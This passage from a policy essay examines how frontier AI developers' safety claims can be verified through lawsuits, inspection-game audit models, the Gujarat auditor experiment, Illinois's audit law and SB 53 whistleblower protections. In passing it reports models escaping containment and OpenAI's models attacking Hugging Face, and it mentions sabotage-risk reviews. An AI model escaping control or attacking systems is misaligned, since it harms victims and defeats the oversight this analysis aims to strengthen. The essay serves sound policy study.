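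The cases that reach court are also unusual. Cruise's omission came to light because its car injured somebody on a public street and a camera recorded it. OpenAI's models attacked a company that could detect them. In another suit over AI claims, the court largely credited allegations that a system relied on manual work by 100 IT employees, because staff had supported those allegations (Alston & Bird, 2025). A developer that overstates its safeguards will probably never appear in a list of such cases if it has no accident, no victim able to detect an attack and no employees willing to speak.

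Lawsuits can also make the problem look larger than it is. Plaintiffs sometimes sue companies that did nothing wrong, and a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of fighting it. A rising number of suits also does not prove that deception is spreading. The recent increase in investor suits about AI that Pao and colleagues cite happened almost entirely in 2024. More AI companies, investors or interested lawyers could explain it.

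Comparing developers by the number of lawsuits against them would be especially misleading. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, which could mean that their models never escaped, that nobody noticed an escape, or that the companies chose not to disclose one.

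## Outside testing, audits and whistleblowers

Lawsuits over safety statements test only the claims that someone happens to have evidence against. Outside testing of models, audits of developers' records and protection for employees who report false statements are deliberate ways to find such evidence. Suppose half of all developers have working safeguards, all developers claim to have them, and a reliable auditor checks one claim in five. Readers learn whether those claims are true, but each unchecked claim is still as likely to be false as true. Audits make the unchecked claims more believable only if the risk of being audited stops some developers from making false ones.

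### How often to audit

The standard model of that risk is the inspection game. A developer either describes its safeguards accurately or overclaims, and the regulator either audits the claim or accepts it. The developer gains *G* from an overclaim that isn't audited and loses *F*, which includes any fine and lost business, from one that is. The regulator spends *k* on an audit and loses *H*, which is larger than *k*, when nobody catches an overclaim.

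| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claim | Developer 0, regulator −*k* | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Overclaim | Developer −*F*, regulator −*k* | Developer *G*, regulator −*H* |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the regulator always audited, no developer would overclaim and the audits would waste money. If it never audited, every developer would overclaim and an audit would be worth its cost. In equilibrium, each side therefore acts unpredictably, with odds that leave the other indifferent. If *p* is the chance of an audit and *q* the chance of an overclaim, then

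$$(1-p)G=pF\;\Longrightarrow\;p=\frac{G}{G+F},\qquad\qquad k=qH\;\Longrightarrow\;q=\frac kH .$$

The table uses *G* = 10, *k* = 2 and *H* = 10.

| Penalty *F* | Audit rate | Overclaim rate | Claims that are uncaught overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 16% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 40 cuts the audit rate from about 0.91 to 0.2 but leaves overclaiming unchanged. A heavier penalty would make developers more honest if audits stayed as frequent, but the regulator would then find too few overclaims to justify its audits and would audit less. The regulator's average loss is 2 in every row, because its losses from uncaught overclaims rise by exactly as much as its spending on audits falls.

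This result assumes that the regulator decides case by case whether an audit is worthwhile and gains nothing from the penalty. If the regulator kept the penalty, the overclaim rate would be *k*/(*H* + *F*), or 4% at *F* = 40. The result also assumes that there are enough auditors. If the regulator can audit at most 30% of claims, every developer overclaims at a penalty of 20, because deterring them would take an audit rate of 33%. At a penalty of 25, the necessary rate falls to 29% and only a fifth of developers overclaim. Penalties may therefore matter a great deal for AI, where few people are qualified to audit.

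A regulator that can commit to an audit rate does much better. With *F* = 40, it could announce that it will audit 21% of claims, whatever it expects to find. An overclaim would then lose the developer 0.5 on average, so no developer would overclaim, and the regulator would spend 0.42 per claim instead of losing 2. With *F* = 1, it would have to audit 92% of claims and spend 1.84. When the regulator commits to a rate, then, a larger penalty saves money without letting more overclaims through. But the regulator must keep paying for audits that never find anything, and a legislature looking for savings may cut them. A law that requires an audit every year makes such cuts harder.

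A regulator's commitment to auditing cannot make up for poor audits. If an audit catches an overclaim with probability *d*, deterrence requires an audit rate of at least *G*/[*d*(*G* + *F*)]. With *G* = 10, *F* = 40 and *d* = 0.5, the regulator must audit 40% of claims. If *d* is below 0.2, even auditing every claim would not deter overclaiming.

How a government pays private regulators affects how well they do their job. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled private regulators whose effort AI companies can see before deciding how safely to behave. Under a "bounty" scheme, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and has no reason to stay good. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" incentives, which pay a regulator unless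 the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

Suppose that careful monitoring costs a private regulator 1, and the government pays it a fee of 3 but takes the fee back if it discovers that the regulator missed a problem. A careful regulator keeps 2. A careless one keeps 1.5 on average if the government discovers half of its misses, but 2.25 if the government discovers only a quarter. The scheme therefore works only if the government can discover enough of the regulators' misses.

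### Auditors as interested parties

An auditor that the developer hires has its own reasons to shade the truth. Let *W* be the future fees it would lose by reporting a client's faults, *x* the chance that somebody re-checks its work, and *P* what it loses if a re-check exposes a false pass. The auditor reports honestly if

$$xP\ge W .$$

With *W* = 5 and *P* = 20, somebody must re-check at least a quarter of the auditor's reports. If nobody re-checks them, the auditor passes every client, and a pass is no more informative than the developer's own assurance.

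*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid. Auditors needed certification, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and risked losing their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently took few measurements or none.

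The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

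Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of particulate readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest firms.

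The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

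Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, although the researchers did not randomise when it began.

### What carries over to AI

Evaluators of AI models often depend on developers for both access and fees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for such work. The report also says developers should state how long and how deeply outside evaluators could examine a model, who paid them and what they were free to publish. An evaluator that had two days with a model and needed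 permission to publish gives much weaker assurance than one that had a month and could publish freely.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they may still need developers' cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview because the model was not on general release. The European Commission has stronger powers, since the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Outsiders can also review a developer's reasoning. In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and broadly agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but reviewers who don't run their own tests have to rely on the developer's evidence.

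Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents.

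| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central fund | The developer |
| What pay may depend on | Whatever the two agree | Accuracy, from the second year | Not the results |
| Independent re-checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |

Illinois has thus kept the main features of Gujarat's old system. A developer may not pay an auditor more for a passing result, but it can replace an auditor whose report it disliked, so *W* is still positive. The auditor's main reason to be honest is to protect its reputation. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so a later accident could embarrass the auditor.

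Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of its administrative costs and could collect audit fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. Many of their staff may also hope to work for a developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, shows how small the field is. Of the people who worked on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. Such moves spread expertise but make an evaluator's independence harder to judge.

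Re-checks of AI audits would also be less conclusive than those in Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers used the same standard methods, so a large gap between their results usually meant that the auditor was wrong. Two honest AI evaluators can get different results because they prompt the model differently or give it different tools. A re-checker would need the same version of the model and a record of exactly what the auditor did. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy or remove material, which could make that record hard to keep.

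Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More accurate audits of AI developers would change little if no official were willing to impose comparable penalties.

### When rival informants reveal the truth

A regulator can also learn from people who disagree with the developer. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision. Suppose a model's hazard is 0.6, and both the developer, who wants lighter regulation, and a watchdog, who wants stricter regulation, can prove it. The watchdog benefits from proving the hazard if the regulator is about to set strictness at 0.4, and the developer benefits from proving it if the regulator is about to choose 0.8. In both cases the regulator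 ends up choosing 0.6. It does not have to be suspicious of silence, as unravelling requires, because one side has a reason to disclose the hazard whenever the regulator is about to set the wrong strictness.

A regulator can rely on interested parties to reveal the truth only if every wrong decision would hurt someone who knows the truth, can prove it and would prefer the right decision. Two informants with the same interests are no better than one. Competitors would like a regulator to restrict a rival's model, but they have much less reason to reveal a hazard that would bring stricter rules for the whole industry. If every laboratory struggles to contain its models, each has a reason to keep quiet about the others. Competitors are more useful for correcting a company's exaggerated claims about its own product, especially if they can test it themselves.

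Watchdogs often want stricter rules but rarely have inside evidence. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system card with its framework because both were public, but it could not test whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Hugging Face could report the attack by OpenAI's models because it was the victim and had its own logs. Few victims of a model's misbehaviour will be as well equipped. Employees have the best evidence, but many own shares in the company and all depend on it for their jobs.

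### Tobacco and the limits of disclosure

The history of tobacco shows how critics with good evidence can still fail to correct a false impression. *The California Report* recounts that strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. An American Cancer Society study published in 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product", and manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also supported organisations that called for more studies.

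The first federal rule on cigarette labels, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line in place of a stronger warning. It was true, but it left out much of what the companies knew.

Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires that people can recognize proof. Smokers heard from both the tobacco companies and their critics, but most could not judge which research was sound. The companies therefore only had to make the dispute look unresolved, without refuting the evidence. An independent body with access to their files could have revealed that the companies' own scientists agreed with the critics. Instead, the evidence came out through lawsuits, which the companies settled in 1998 at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

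*The California Report* concludes that transparency alone is not enough and that independent parties must verify what companies say. It does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Verification is more urgent for AI than it was for tobacco because outsiders may be unable to study an unreleased model at all, whereas any competent epidemiologist could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers.

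### Trusting and verifying in California

The report's slogan was "trust but verify", meaning that developers would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and others would check. SB 53 did more to require disclosure than to provide for outside checks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators removed a provision for third-party audits before the bill passed. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step but says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, the state depends heavily on employees to tell it when a developer's published account is false.

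Sources disagree about how far the law protects those employees. The Public Press reports that late amendments limited protection to staff in safety roles and, with narrow exceptions, to harm that has already happened. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a "covered employee" "quite narrow". But Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and a misleading safety statement now breaks the law.

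| Who reports | A misleading statement or other breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

The Institute's reading fits the law better. The list of incidents involving death or injury determines whose job qualifies, not what that person may report. A covered employee may warn of a "specific and substantial danger" before anybody gets hurt. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and an engineer who sees a safeguard failing may not know whether the failure could harm 5 people or more than 50, the law's threshold. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that much depends on how the state interprets the law.

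SB 53's most serious gap for misleading disclosures is that its whistleblower protections exclude contractors, a change listed in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. SB 53 would not protect a contractor who found that a system card misreported the results and told the Attorney General. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of less serious dangers.

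A false disclosure is much more likely to be exposed when many people feel able to report it. Suppose that 20 people know a system card is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64%. If only five feel safe enough to consider reporting it, the chance falls to 23%. A developer can lower the chance just as much by letting fewer people see the results.

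Legal protection may also be too weak to change an employee's mind. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages. The risk of losing shares may matter more. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI had abandoned the practice a few months earlier. For example, an employee with a 20% chance of losing $3 million in shares would face an expected loss of $600,000, and SB 53 does not mention such losses.

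Protected reports go to managers or the government, so the public may never hear of them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief the board every quarter. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody had told them.

### Cost, secrecy and weak standards

A $5 million audit would cost any developer that Illinois covers less than 1% of its revenue. Expert time is scarcer than money, and auditors might otherwise spend it finding flaws. Cheaper audits are still worth pursuing, because in the inspection game without commitment, halving the audit cost *k* halves the rate of overclaiming. Illinois takes a small step toward cheaper audits by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make claims easier to compare across models.

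Developers also fear losing trade secrets through whistleblowers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that the bill's supporters had taken this fear seriously. Audits can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the material. Illinois lets developers make auditors work on site, limit their note-taking and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. But even the state receives a redacted report, so officials may have to trust an auditor whom the developer chose. If a government reviewer with full access rechecked a sample of audits, only a few more people would see the secrets.

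Lawyers object that an honest audit creates evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that plaintiffs could use the findings in court. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A developer could respond by fixing its faults before the audit, as the law intends, or by writing fewer frank internal documents, which would leave the auditor with less to find. A lack of documents would hinder an auditor less if it also interviewed staff and ran some tests itself.

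Even an honest and thorough auditor can only compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer wrote, and almost any safeguards would satisfy a vague framework. Readers who take a pass as proof of safety would then be worse informed than with no audit. The Illinois audit has an advantage because it covers compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks, which also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore report that a system card contradicts the developer's own test results, even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework.
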